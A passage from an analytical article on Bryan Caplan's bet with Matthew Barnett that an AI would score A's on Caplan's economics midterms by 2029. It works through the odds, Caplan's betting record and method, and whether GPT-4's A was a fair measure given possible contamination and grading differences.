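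The odds are clearer in Caplan's other bets. If the world survives, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200 for his $100, with the $200 adjusted for inflation using the consumer price index. Greg Colburn, who took Yudkowsky's side of the same bet in 2026, received $250 and owes $500, also adjusted for inflation. In the growth bet, Caplan staked $2,000 against Barnett's $500, with both amounts tied to the S&P 500 stock index, so Barnett breaks even if his chance of winning is 500/2,500, or 20%. A later growth bet between other people, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), has the same ratio. A group including the philosopher William MacAskill put up $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner, at stated odds of 4:1.

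### Five A's out of six

Barnett's chance of winning depends on how likely his AI is to get an A on each exam. Call that probability p, and suppose for now that the exams are independent, so that the result on one doesn't change the chances on the others. The AI gets six A's with probability p⁶. Barnett also wins if it gets five A's and one lower grade. Any of the six exams could be the one with the lower grade, and each of these six outcomes has probability p⁵(1 − p). His total chance is therefore:

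6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

At p = 0.8, the first term is 0.393 and the second is 0.262, so they sum to 0.655. The table gives rounded figures for other values of p.

| Chance of an A on each exam (p) | Exactly five A's | Six A's | Barnett wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 2% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 19% | 5% | 23% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 12% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 39% | 26% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 53% | 89% |
| 0.95 | 23% | 74% | 97% |

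Barnett was betting that an AI would reliably get A's on Caplan's midterms. An AI with a 70% chance of an A on each midterm would be one of Caplan's better students, but it would lose the bet more often than not. Barnett needed that chance to be about 74% to have even odds of winning, and about 78% to have the 60% odds at which he would break even after inflation.

One reader who expected AI to transform the world still liked Caplan's side of the bet, doubting that even Larry Summers, the Harvard economist and former Treasury Secretary, would get an A- on five of the six exams without knowing what Caplan had emphasized in class.

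The right of appeal could improve Barnett's odds considerably. Suppose p is 0.8 and Tabarrok agrees to replace one exam on which the AI didn't get an A. An AI with four A's would then get another chance at a fifth, which raises Barnett's overall probability of winning from 66% to 85%. He can't count on this, since Tabarrok would first have to find something wrong with the exam or the grade.

### What Caplan's forecasts imply

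After GPT-4 got its A, Caplan wrote that he wouldn't have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in three years, and "a 50/50 A/B mix by 2029". If that means a 50% chance of an A on each exam, Barnett had an 11% chance of winning the bet and Caplan an 89% chance. With $500 at stake on each side, Caplan would have gained about $390 on average, before counting the benefit of holding Barnett's money for six years.

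However, he wrote this after seeing the result, and people tend to remember their own forecasts as more accurate than they were. The wording is also vague. An outcome that wouldn't have surprised him may still have been near the top of what he thought possible, in which case he would have put Barnett's chance below 11%. He may also have pictured three A's and three B's, which would leave Barnett two A's short.

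Caplan still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning "via luck", which leaves Barnett 85–90% and corresponds to a p of about 0.88 to 0.91. Both of Caplan's figures concern the AIs of 2029, so within about three months his estimate of their chance of an A on each exam had gone from around 0.5 to around 0.9. His reference to luck fits the calculation, because an AI with a 90% chance of an A on each exam will still miss an A on at least two out of six about 11% of the time.

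Traders later gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning, which corresponds to a p of about 0.92. The 7% figure is also listed under Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*

These conversions assume that the exams are independent, which they aren't. The same AI takes all six, and Caplan writes and grades them all. If the AI is bad at guessing which points he wants, it will probably lose marks on every exam. Above all, nobody in January 2023 knew how good the AIs of 2029 would be, and that uncertainty affects all six exams.

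Suppose Caplan had seen a 50% chance of an excellent AI by 2029, with a 90% chance of an A on each exam, and a 50% chance of a poor one, with only a 10% chance. The average chance of an A is still 50%. But Barnett wins 89% of the time with the excellent AI and almost never with the poor one, so his overall chance is 44% instead of 11%. In the extreme case, where the AI always gets the same grade on all six exams, the five-of-six rule has no effect and Barnett's chance is p, or 50%. Caplan's remark about a mix of A's and B's therefore doesn't prove that he had a safe bet. If he was very unsure how fast AI would improve, he may have had only a modest advantage.

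Correlation makes less difference to Caplan's later estimate. If p is 0.9, Barnett wins 89% of the time with independent exams and 90% of the time if all six grades are always the same. Partial correlation can lower his chance slightly. If there is a five-in-six chance that the AI's p is 0.98 and a one-in-six chance that it is 0.5, the average is still 0.9, but Barnett's chance is 85%. These figures are all within or close to the 85–90% that Caplan's estimate gave Barnett.

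### Why two A's did not settle the bet

GPT-4's A's on two midterms didn't settle the bet, which requires six midterms, and Barnett hadn't named GPT-4 as his chosen AI. The two A's also left room for doubt about whether GPT-4 could have met the bet's terms. A model with an even chance of an A on each exam would get two out of two 25% of the time but would win the bet only 11% of the time.

A rough, standard calculation starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then revises those probabilities in light of two A's in two attempts. It gives the same model a 7/12 chance, or 58%, of getting at least five A's on six further exams. Barnett therefore had some reason to doubt that current AI was good enough, but his chance of winning was better than 58% because he could wait almost six years and use a stronger model than GPT-4.

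The Guardian's interviewer wrongly told Caplan that an AI had already met the five-A target ("and now one has"), and he did not correct the error. The article's introduction was more accurate, stating only that he looked likely to lose. About eight hours after publication, the newspaper made a minor edit to one of his answers but did not correct the question. Caplan may have contributed to the confusion by summarizing the target on his blog as "5 out of 6 of my exams", without mentioning that these had to be his most recent midterms. The article quoted that summary.

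Business Insider gave the target as "6 out of 7", which would be a harder bet for Barnett to win. If the AI had an 80% chance of an A on each exam, it would have a 58% chance of earning at least six A's on seven exams, compared with 66% for at least five on six. The title of Manifold's question on the bet makes Barnett's side sound easier to win than it is, since it refers to whether an AI "can pass his exams in 2029". Many colleges count a D as a pass, and ChatGPT had already earned a D before Barnett proposed the bet.

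## Why Caplan expected to win: base rates and an unbeaten betting record

Caplan explained his side of the bet in the post announcing it. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and he cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's maxim that nothing is as important as you think it is while you are thinking about it. Two claims about AI had also failed when he checked them himself. ChatGPT got a D, and DALL-E couldn't draw panels for his graphic novel. He allowed that AI could be the exception, but he doubted it.

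Kahneman's maxim helps to explain how so many intelligent people could be wrong at once. Caplan's friends were thinking about ChatGPT a great deal that winter, and if attention alone makes something seem important, their excitement was weak evidence that the software was important. But Barnett can win even if AI is unimportant, because the bet is only about whether it can earn A's on Caplan's economics exams.

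### What the 95% describes

Whether a technology grossly underdelivers depends on what was promised, and AI's admirers were promising much more than good grades in labor economics. If AI learned to earn A's on every college exam but had little other use, Caplan would be right about the hype and still lose to Barnett. So even if only 5% of technologies live up to their promises, Barnett's chance of winning could be much higher than 5%. It could also be lower, because Caplan grades strictly.

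Some of Caplan's readers noticed this gap. One commenter on Bet On It thought AI was at least 90% likely to be a very useful tool in many fields by 2030, but far less likely to replace whole fields. The commenter couldn't tell which of these Caplan was estimating. Another predicted that by 2029 everyone would know that AI aces college exams, but still expected Caplan to win because his exams are idiosyncratic and the models learn from conventional textbooks.

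Caplan also didn't say which technologies he counted, and his figure depends on that choice. The failure rate must be very high among all products ever promoted as revolutionary, but it would presumably be lower among technologies that were already passing tests they had failed a year or two before.

Barnett took his base rate from a different set of past cases, or reference class. He used the recent history of language models. If they kept improving for another six years at anything like the speed of the previous ten, an A was a modest prediction.

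Barnett had probably learned this lesson from his own mistake. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, he and another researcher, Tamay Besiroglu, had offered to bet against people who expected AI to match human abilities soon. They listed milestones they expected AI to reach slowly, such as scoring above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Later, in a comment under *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, someone who appears to be Barnett wrote that he had underestimated the pace of progress and hadn't realized that, on past trends, the two men would lose unless progress slowed "by a lot".

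Predicting from a trend is riskier than predicting from a base rate drawn from hundreds of cases. There had been only a few generations of language models by 2023, and many things improve quickly for a few years and then stop. But the trend was at least relevant to the bet, because it concerned the quality of an AI's answers to questions.

### Always saying no

One reader objected that Caplan could never identify a breakthrough with his rule. Someone who applies a 95% failure rate to every new technology will always predict "no" and be right at least 95% of the time, but will miss every technology that transforms the world until it is too obvious to ignore.

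The best reply came from another reader, who said that a base rate is only supposed to be the starting point. A 5% chance of a real breakthrough means starting odds of 1 to 19. Using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the forecaster then multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the evidence would be with a breakthrough than with a disappointment.

| How many times better the evidence fits a breakthrough | Revised chance of a breakthrough |
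|---|---|
| 1 (it fits both equally well) | 5% |
| 4 | 17% |
| 19 | 50% |
| 171 | 90% |

A forecaster who works this way can recognize a breakthrough early if the evidence is strong enough. The first reader accepted this but thought it counted against Caplan, because the abilities AI had gained in the previous couple of years were "far more than enough to overcome 19:1 odds".

The answer depends on how often technologies that end in disappointment first improve very fast. Suppose 80% of real breakthroughs and 20% of disappointments do. Fast improvement is then four times as likely with a breakthrough as with a disappointment, which puts the chance of a breakthrough at 17%, and Caplan could reasonably have stayed skeptical. If only 4% of disappointments improve that fast first, the ratio is 20 and the chance is slightly better than even. Neither Caplan nor either reader offered a count. Caplan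 did treat the D as evidence against AI, but it was only slightly worse than he had predicted and shouldn't have changed his view much.

After GPT-4 got its A, Caplan wrote that "Base rates have clearly failed me" and called the software "the exception that proves the rule". He blamed base rates a little too much, because a rule that is right 95% of the time should still fail once in 20 cases. His bigger mistakes were using a rate about hype to predict exam grades and giving the trend so little weight.

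### How he had won before

Caplan had not yet lost a bet with his method. In *Why I Win*, Caplan (2016) credited his success to two habits. He takes the "outside view", starting from long-run averages and presuming that the latest news is "distracting trivia". He also watches for people who treat exaggeration as literal truth, and rushes to bet against them. His slogan was to target thinkers who say "This time it's different." In January 2023 many people were saying that about ChatGPT, so the bet with Barnett looked like his usual kind.

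By April 2016 Caplan had listed 22 bets. He had won nine and lost none, and 13 were still open. He had 14 wins by June 2017, 20 by January 2020 and 23 when he opened his new blog in 2022. Barnett credited him with 24 in March 2023. The count is slightly imprecise. One entry was an offer of up to five $100 bets that the government's 2008 bank rescue would end with a shortfall, and a reader asked whether anybody had accepted. A commenter on Econlib (2020) pointed out that some entries were bets with several people, so Caplan had won more often than he claimed.

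Most of Caplan's bets were that something dramatic would not happen. The first entry in his *My Complete Bet Inventory* is from 2007, when he staked $200 against $1 that the libertarian congressman Ron Paul would not be the next president, so he needed a 99.5% chance of winning to break even. He also bet that France, Germany and Italy would still be using the euro at the end of 2010, that US inflation would not reach 10% before 2016, and that Donald Trump would not drop out of the 2016 Republican race before Jeb Bush.

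Some bets were harder to win. In January 2008 Caplan bet that ten years later a gallon of gas would cost no more than $3 in 2008 dollars. A reader recalled him reasoning that gas prices rise slowly over the decades, with occasional spikes that fade within a couple of years. Caplan won, but might have lost without the boom in fracking. In 2016 he bet against Hillary Clinton at 2:1 and won, but could have lost if a few votes in the Midwest had gone the other way. He reported in Bet On It's *I Win My European Unemployment Bet* that he had also beaten the economist John Quiggin, by betting that unemployment in western Europe would average at least 1.5 percentage points more than in the United States from 2009 to 2018.

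Caplan judged at least one of the wins himself. Daniel Reeves bet $500 against Caplan's $250 that a book about climate change would make Caplan reverse his view on some important policy question. Caplan read the book and reported on Econlib that it hadn't, and Reeves paid. In the same report, Caplan said he had warned Reeves not to overestimate his open-mindedness.

The bet with Cowen shows the method at its best. In September 2013 Cowen gave Caplan 10:1 odds that US unemployment would not fall below 5% in the next 20 years. Cowen would owe $10 as soon as it fell below 5%, and Caplan would owe $1 in 2033 if it never did. At those odds Caplan needed only a 9% chance of winning to break even. He thought his chance was far better because he had looked at every year since 1948. Unemployment shoots up unpredictably, he wrote in *I Win My Long-Term Unemployment Bet with Tyler* on Bet On It, but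 after each peak it reliably falls by about one percentage point a year. It had peaked at 10% around January 2010, so he expected 5% by January 2015. It reached 4.9% in January 2016, a year later than he expected but more than 17 years before the deadline.

In that bet, Caplan predicted that unemployment, which was well above 5% in 2013, would keep falling at its usual speed. Ten years later, Barnett reasoned the same way about language models, though he had a much shorter history to work from.

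### Thirty days from losing

Caplan's narrowest win was a bet about countries leaving the European Union. In *America Alone*, the conservative writer Mark Steyn repeated a forecast that the EU would collapse by 2020 and called it "rather cautious". Caplan saw a chance to bet, as he wrote on Econlib (2008), and offered $100 at even odds that no member country with more than 10 million people would officially withdraw before 1 January 2020. Steyn accepted, as did Caplan's fellow blogger David Henderson, who didn't expect a collapse but thought Caplan had made the terms too generous.

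In June 2016 Britain voted to leave, and Steyn seemed to declare victory. Caplan (2016) replied, "I now think he will win, but the terms are not yet satisfied." Some readers told him to pay up and lose with dignity, but Henderson, who had $100 on the bet, agreed that Caplan hadn't lost yet. Caplan ended up winning, because Britain left on 31 January 2020, 30 days after the deadline. He took almost the same position on his bet with Barnett in 2023.

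In Econlib's *I Win My EU Bet* (2020), Caplan wrote that he "clearly got lucky", though he had expected any attempt to leave the EU to meet a long series of obstacles. He had also spent far too much of the previous two years checking the betting odds and wondering whether he could save his perfect record, and he promised to remember that before betting again. Steyn conceded without excuses, and Caplan called his response "quite admirable".

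The bet tested Steyn's belief only roughly. He had predicted the collapse of the whole union, but Caplan asked whether one large country would leave, to make the bet attractive and easy to settle. If Britain had left 31 days sooner, Caplan would have lost even though the EU hadn't collapsed. The bet with Barnett has the same weakness, because the two men disagreed about whether AI deserved the excitement but bet on exam grades.

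### What 23 wins in a row can show

Caplan argued on Econlib (2017), when he had won 14 out of 14 bets, that a betting record is good evidence of a person's judgment. A single bet proves little, he wrote, because the winner may have been lucky or the loser may have offered foolish odds. But someone who wins ten out of ten "almost certainly has superior knowledge and judgment". He compared a bet to a tennis match and a betting record to a tennis ranking. Yudkowsky agreed in the comments that Caplan's many wins meant something, and warned other readers not to be "too smart to see the bloody obvious".

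What it means depends on how safe the bets were. If a bettor has the same chance of winning each bet, and the bets are independent, his chance of winning 23 in a row is that chance multiplied by itself 23 times:

| Chance of winning each bet | Chance of winning all 23 |
|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 1 in 8.4 million |
| 70% | 1 in 3,700 |
| 80% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 95% | 31% |

Someone with a 50% chance of winning each bet would almost never win 23 in a row, so Caplan's chances must have been better than that. The table doesn't show whether he was good at predicting the future or good at choosing easy bets. The streak is some evidence that he chose easy bets, because it is more than three times as likely if he had a 95% chance of winning each one as if he had a 90% chance.

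In January 2020 Sumner, who shares many of Caplan's economic views, went through Caplan's first 20 wins and judged that he would have taken the same side in most of them and won about 16. At that rate, a bettor has an 80% chance of winning each bet but only a 1.2% chance of winning 20 in a row. Sumner called the record "truly extraordinary", even allowing for how often Caplan had the more sensible side. In a later post he was less impressed and compared many of Caplan's bets to "stealing candy from a baby", though he admitted that he would have lost the one on Brexit.

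Readers' usual complaint is that Caplan picks his opponents. Unlike a tennis player, who has to face whoever the draw sends, he can search online for the wildest prediction and challenge its author. *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a post on Statistical Modeling, a statistics blog at Columbia University, described this selectivity more kindly, praising his judgment about "what pitches to swing at". A commenter there pointed out that Caplan has never said how many bets he turned down. Another said he finds willing losers because the stakes are small, and people will make a $20 or $100 bet they half expect to lose, because they enjoy making the statement.

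One reader compared Caplan's betting to shooting fish in a barrel but still found it useful. Pundits gain attention from bold, vague forecasts and suffer little when they are wrong. When Caplan offers to bet, they have to name a number and a date, and they usually settle on a more modest forecast. Steyn, for example, went from predicting the collapse of the EU to predicting the exit of one member.

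Counting wins also ignores the odds. A bettor who repeatedly risks $200 to win $1 can win 199 times, lose once and end up a dollar behind. Someone who bets on long shots at generous odds may lose most of his bets and still make money. One reader told Caplan that 50 wins and 10 losses at equal stakes would be a better record than 20 wins and no losses, because a bettor who never loses must be passing up good opportunities. That is correct if the goal is to make money. Caplan mostly wanted to expose overconfidence, and the number of wins is a reasonable measure for that purpose, as another reader said in his defense.

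The bets are also not independent. Caplan wins nearly all of them if the world stays fairly normal, so one great upheaval could make him lose several at once. In 2017 a reader suggested, half seriously, that if Caplan ever started losing, it might be an early sign of "serious unraveling".

None of this helped much in predicting the result of the bet with Barnett. Another reader had objected in 2017 that 14 wins on one subject would be more impressive than single wins on 14 subjects, since nobody is an expert on everything. The 22 bets in the 2016 inventory cover elections, prices, jobs, epidemics and birth rates, and none is about what a new technology will be able to do. Barnett had also approached Caplan, rather than being picked by him, and his prediction was fairly modest.

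### Cowen's case against betting

Cowen paid his $10 in 2016 and said he was glad to, since he doubted ten dollars of his had ever made someone else so happy. But he didn't think Caplan had won the argument. In Marginal Revolution's *The employment to population ratio, revisited* (2016), he admitted he had relied too much on the unemployment rate, which counts only people who are looking for work. The share of the population with jobs had recovered only partly, and he still thought something lasting had changed in the labor market. He wrote that betting locks people into positions, gets them rooting for one outcome, and turns the result into a status contest. He felt "I'm the one who won the bet" because he was the only one of the two admitting what he had got wrong.

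Caplan answered on Econlib almost line by line. He agreed that betting locks people in, in that it makes them state their position clearly. He considered losing an "ironclad reason" to trust a theory and its holder less than before, though not proof that the theory is false. One of his readers thought this too strong, because someone who takes 20:1 odds on an event he considers 10% likely has made a good bet and still expects to lose. That defense doesn't work for Cowen, who gave the long odds himself. Giving them made sense only if he was at least 91% sure, and the event he considered so unlikely happened in less than two and a half years.

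Caplan's conduct in 2023 is some evidence against Cowen's fear that bets lock people into their opinions. Caplan had $500 and a perfect betting record at stake, but he still reversed his opinion of AI within three months.

Cowen had a more basic objection, which he had been making since at least 2013. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, he likened small personal bets to loyalty to a sports team and argued that people show what they really think by whom they marry and how they spend their money and time. Tabarrok disagreed on the blog they share, calling a bet "a tax on bullshit" and saying that even small bets make people speak more carefully. Cowen worried that an obligation to bet would become a tax on ideas. In Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, Caplan concluded that the betting norm is a tax on thinking out loud and then refusing to back down when listeners offer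 constructive criticism.

Cowen also asked why Caplan didn't own a successful hedge fund if he could see the future better than other people. Caplan replied in Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* (2021) that a correct forecast earns nothing on the stock market if the market already agrees with it, but it can still win a bet against a person who disagrees. One reader thought this conceded the point, because someone who knows only what the market knows has no special insight and is merely good at finding suckers.

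Caplan's other answer was a thought experiment in Bet On It's *Omniscience is Not Enough*, written in the summer of 2020. Suppose that in March of that year he had known in advance every country's economic output, unemployment and coronavirus deaths. He would have expected stock markets to fall by at least two-thirds and stay there. They recovered almost completely, so he could have lost everything. He also admitted that few able people compete at public betting, and that if a tenth of the graduates of MIT and Caltech took it up seriously, his record would be "lost in the shuffle". Barnett, his opponent in the AI bet, is a Berkeley computer science graduate who took up public betting.

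One reader proposed a test that would meet most of these objections. Caplan could publish 50 or 100 predictions for the coming year with a probability for each, then check whether the things he called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time. He wouldn't need opponents, and safe predictions wouldn't inflate his record, because he would have to give them high probabilities.

### The climate bet

Caplan is also very likely to lose a bet he made in June 2014 with Yoram Bauman, an economist and stand-up comedian. Global temperatures had risen little for some years, which people then called the pause. Caplan asked Bauman on Twitter how long the pause would have to last before Bauman switched from "do something" to "wait and see". Caplan (2014) confirmed the terms of the bet that followed. He wins if the average global temperature in 2015–2029 is no more than 0.05°C above the average in 2000–2014.

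Caplan asked for 2:1 odds, and Bauman was so confident that he gave him 3:1, staking $1,000 against $333.33. At those odds, Caplan needed a 25% chance of winning to break even on average. Tabarrok joined him at 5:1. Bauman also suggested doubling the stakes every year until somebody gave in, but Caplan declined. The UN's climate panel was projecting warming of about 0.2°C per decade. The midpoints of the two periods being compared are 15 years apart, so the projected rise was 0.3°C, six times the largest rise that would still let Caplan win.

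The bet went badly for Caplan from the start. After three years, Bauman calculated that Caplan would win only if temperatures over the remaining 12 averaged about 0.3°C less than they had so far. Caplan said in 2018 that he wouldn't start fretting until 2025 or so. According to the 2026 update on Bauman's site, Stand-Up Economist, temperatures in 2015–2025 averaged 1.01°C above the 20th-century mean, and the threshold for the full 15 years is 0.68°C above it. For Caplan to win, temperatures in 2026–2029 must average 0.25°C below that mean, a sudden cooling of about 1.25°C.

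The first of those four years, 2026, is nearly over and has been very hot. *State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026) gave it a 67% chance of passing 2024 as the warmest year on record. According to AP's *'Crazy' November record heat was so far above normal* (2026), November reached temperatures that many climate models hadn't projected for another seven or eight years. Even if 2026 turns out no warmer than the average since 2015, the next three years would have to average about 0.67°C below the 20th-century mean.

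In both this bet and the one with Barnett, Caplan bet that nothing unusual would happen, and in both he seems to have misjudged what that would look like. By his own method, he should have expected warming, because the long-run record showed it and the pause was recent news, which he says he treats as noise. With AI, too, the undramatic forecast was that models would keep improving as they had been. Caplan had forecast this way when he bet that unemployment would keep falling.

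The climate bet can't be officially settled until the 2029 temperatures are known, about a year after the deadline for the exams. If Caplan loses both bets and doesn't concede to Bauman early, Barnett will end his streak.

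## Was GPT-4's A a fair measure?

Caplan gave up his low opinion of AI because of an exam grade, but there were good reasons to distrust that grade. He had put the questions and his model answers online two months before OpenAI released GPT-4. He knew he was grading GPT-4's answers. Two of the questions asked only what a particular author had written, and readers thought the answers to others were debatable.

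### Had GPT-4 seen the answers?

In the post announcing the A, Caplan wrote that the most natural explanation was that his January post was in GPT-4's training data. But several knowledgeable friends assured him that there was no new training data.

A comment under the post by a reader of Bet On It supports the friends, though the reader meant it as a warning. It quoted researchers who had tested GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests. The model regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021, but none published after 12 September. Given the title of one problem, it even produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared. So GPT-4 did memorize some of its training text, and a model trained on a question can look much more able than it is. But the dates also suggest that the training text ended in September 2021, about a year before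 Caplan wrote the 2022 midterm and 16 months before he posted the answers.

GPT-4's mistakes are further evidence that it hadn't memorized Caplan's answer key. It answered "False" to the question about the licensing of mechanics, for Gray and again for Barnett. In the key, Caplan explains in one short sentence that this licensing reduces supply and raises wages. GPT-4 would probably have got the question right if it had memorized the key.

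The new midterm was a cleaner test. It came from a course called Economic Problems and Public Policies, which Caplan was teaching for the first time, so there were no old exams or keys to learn from. It has six questions worth 15 points each, which students answer in four to six sentences, and no true-or-false verdicts to guess. Despite the "Fall 2023" in its heading, his students had presumably taken it that spring, since Caplan already had a curve and knew the top student score. An A starts at 50 points, a B at 26, a C at 15 and a D at 10. (The A range runs up to 120, although the exam has only 90 points. That may be left over from another exam.)

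| Question | GPT-4's mark out of 15 | What Caplan found missing |
|---|---|---|
| When do measures against a pandemic cost more than they save? | 15 | Nothing |
| Why do liberal Californians move to conservative Texas? | 13 | They care less about politics than they claim |
| Should an effective altruist fund a universal basic income, or an experiment with one? | 10 | How badly targeted it is, and the purpose of an experiment |
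| What would it cost to limit welfare to people who can't look after themselves, and why is that hard to adopt? | 13 | Why people would find such a policy harsh |
| Do the benefits of occupational licensing exceed its costs? | 11 | Evidence that licensing lowers quality, and the loss of cheaper options |
| Do the benefits of unpaid internships exceed their costs? | 12 | The comparison with school |
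| **Total** | **74 out of 90** | |

GPT-4 finished 24 points above the cutoff for an A and ahead of every student. Its worst answer still earned two-thirds of the marks.

The pandemic question is the easiest to check because it has a single numerical answer. In its scenario, a population will lose 1,000,000 years of life without government action. Decisive action will reduce the loss to 200,000 years but lower everyone's quality of life by 1% for a year. Students have to say how large the population must be before the action does more harm than good. The action saves 800,000 years of life and takes the equivalent of 0.01 years of life from each person, so the harm equals the benefit when 0.01 × population = 800,000, or at 80 million people.

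A reader of Bet On It used this question to check for copying, starting with Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, which could search the web. In one of its three modes, Bing Chat found Caplan's post, including the answer, but still calculated the wrong number. The reader then wrote a new version, in which banning a harmful technology saves 732 life-years but lowers quality of life by 10% for a year. The answer is 732 ÷ 0.10, or 7,320 people. Bing Chat replied that the value of a life-year was needed, but that value cancels out because it appears on both sides of the equation. Gray gave the new version to GPT-4, which solved it with the same steps it had used for the pandemic question. He also said he hadn't adjusted the exam's wording to get better answers.

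Given this evidence, GPT-4 is very unlikely to have gotten its A's by reciting Caplan's answer key. Luck is also a poor explanation, since the model earned an A in two separate attempts at the 2022 midterm and then the top score in a different course.

GPT-4 had surely seen similar questions, though. One reader, who had never taken Caplan's course, remembered seeing some form of almost every question on the 2022 midterm, and pointed out how much basic economics is online. The model may also have read Caplan's essays. The A is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could reason about unfamiliar problems, but much better evidence that it could get an A from Caplan, which is what the bet is about. Caplan's students also prepare by reading textbooks and his essays.

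### Two runs and two graders

Caplan didn't grade GPT-4 blind, but Barnett had separately given the model the 2022 midterm and graded its answers himself. He gave it 66 points, seven fewer than Caplan did, and warned that he was not an economics professor and might have made mistakes.

| Question | Maximum | Barnett's run, graded by Barnett | Gray's run, graded by Caplan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackouts | 10 | 10 | 6 |
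| Krugman | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Car mechanics | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Landsburg | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Credit markets | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| IQ and college | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Minimum wage | 20 | 8 | 17 |
| Steel and meals | 20 | 9 | 15 |
| **Total** | **100** | **66** | **73** |

Barnett and Caplan reached similar totals, but Barnett gave 8 more points than Caplan on the true-or-false questions and 15 fewer on the two short answers.

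On the true-or-false questions, most of the difference arose because GPT-4 wrote better answers for Barnett. The clearest case is the credit-market question, which GPT-4 got right for Barnett and wrong for Gray. On the blackout question, GPT-4's answer for Barnett said repair workers would benefit, which is Caplan's own example. Its answer for Gray named workers who would have shorter hours. Caplan would probably have given Barnett's versions higher marks too.

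On the short answers, the grading differed more than GPT-4's answers did. Its two answers to the steel question contain the same worked example, and both call services a "significant" part of the economy without adding that most services can't be traded across borders. Barnett gave 9 points and Caplan gave 15. Barnett deducted points because GPT-4 hadn't explained how the American gains by trading with the Mexican, but Caplan didn't deduct points for that omission.

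On the minimum-wage question, Barnett gave 8 points and Caplan gave 17, partly because they graded differently and partly because GPT-4's answers differed. In both runs, GPT-4 wrote that low-skilled workers' pay would buy less and that demand for their labor might increase. Caplan took off 3 points for confusing demand with the quantity demanded and otherwise accepted the answer. Barnett treated the same confusion as a serious error and gave no credit for the possible rise in employment. But the answer he graded was also worse, because GPT-4 had added that automation might cancel out the new jobs in the long run. The nine-point gap can't be divided exactly between the two causes unless each man grades the other's copy.

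Caplan also graded the Krugman question more generously than Barnett did. Barnett awarded 3 points for saying that other industries would hire more people, and withheld 3 because the answer left out rising living standards. Gray's version mentions neither, so it would earn about 4 points under Barnett's scheme, but Caplan gave it 10. Applying Barnett's standards to just this question and the one about steel would lower Gray's run from 73 points to about 61, one point above the cutoff for an A. A stricter mark on the minimum wage question could then make it a B.

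That calculation is a little unfair to GPT-4, because it applies cutoffs based on Caplan's marks to Barnett's stricter marks. A stricter grader would also have given the students lower marks, so an A would have started below 60. GPT-4 therefore probably did better relative to the students than Barnett's 66 suggests.

Neither man seems to have favored his own side of the bet. Barnett, who would gain $500 if AI did well, graded more harshly than Caplan, who had $500 and his unbeaten record to protect. Caplan may even have been too generous on the new midterm. His model answer to the welfare question is that the policy would be very cheap, because 97% of Americans who finish high school, work full-time and marry before having children avoid poverty. GPT-4 mentioned the three steps but not how few people who follow them are poor, and Caplan took off points only for the other half of the answer.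 Even with no marks for that question, GPT-4 would have had 61 points and still earned an A.

Caplan could have mixed GPT-4's answers in with his students' papers before grading them. Because he didn't, nobody knows whether he would have given a student the same marks for the same answers.

### Remembering what an author said

GPT-4 got full marks from Caplan on the two questions about Krugman and Landsburg. Several readers thought this inflated its score, since a language model has read far more than any student and forgets less of it. One of them estimated by how much. GPT-4's other four true-or-false answers earned 6, 3, 4 and 8 points, an average of 5.25. Replacing both 10s with that average gives:

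73 − 20 + (2 × 5.25) = 63.5

The arithmetic is right, and 63.5 is still an A, but only by 3.5 points. It might not have been an A if Caplan had actually dropped those questions, because the students' scores would have changed too. If they had done badly on Krugman and Landsburg, removing those questions would have raised the curve. The same adjustment to Barnett's marks takes GPT-4 from 66 to 65, so the A it gets from his marks doesn't depend on these questions.

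The new midterm tests knowledge of particular authors' work even more. Three of its six questions are about how Caplan explains something, what he argues in one of his essays, or what two researchers found. GPT-4 scored 38 out of 45 on those three and 36 out of 45 on the other three, so the questions about particular authors made little difference to the result.

GPT-4 may not even have remembered the essay. Caplan's argument for unpaid internships is that students may pay tuition for training, so they should also be allowed to pay for it with work. GPT-4 attributed to him the more general argument that both sides agree to the arrangement, so both must expect to benefit. That answer earned 12 points out of 15, though someone who knew only that Caplan is a libertarian could have guessed it. One reader claimed that reading seven of his blog posts at random was enough to pass the exam. That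 is probably an exaggeration, since most of his students had presumably read more than that and the cutoff for an A was still only 50 out of 90.

Another reader wondered whether the students had run out of time. On a long exam of fairly easy questions, a program that answers everything can beat people who leave blanks, even if they understand the subject better. This could explain part of GPT-4's lead over the class, but Caplan didn't publish the time limit. GPT-4 also sometimes exceeded the length limit. Its answer on licensing has about ten sentences and lists five possible reforms, including Caplan's preferred solution, voluntary certification. A student who kept to six sentences would have had fewer chances to name it.

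### Disputed answers

Many readers of the new midterm were more bothered by Caplan's questions than by GPT-4's answers. They called the exam loaded and said it rewarded students for repeating his opinions.

The question about a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, drew the most criticism. Caplan asked whether an effective altruist, someone who tries to give money where it does the most good, should fund one. His answer is no, because the money would go to everyone, whether they need it or not. GPT-4 made a weaker version of this point, that a basic income might do less good than targeted programs, and Caplan reasonably wanted more. But he also penalized GPT-4 for not sharing his conclusion. He deducted marks because it recommended an experiment to collect data, when the real purpose, according to his key, would be to convince supporters that they are wrong. One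 reader objected that an altruist who isn't sure whether a basic income works has a good reason to test it.

Caplan was more tolerant on other questions. He thinks licensing very rarely does more good than harm. If it forces customers to pay $20 more for extra quality they value at $10, each sale destroys $10 of value. GPT-4 wrote that the result depends on the profession. A reader made a similar argument, asking whether a budget airline should be free to save money by hiring unlicensed pilots, and said that economists must also count the costs to other people. On internships, GPT-4 wrote that whether Caplan is right "depends on one's perspective". Caplan gave these two noncommittal answers 11 and 12 points, and said he deducted points for arguments GPT-4 had left out.

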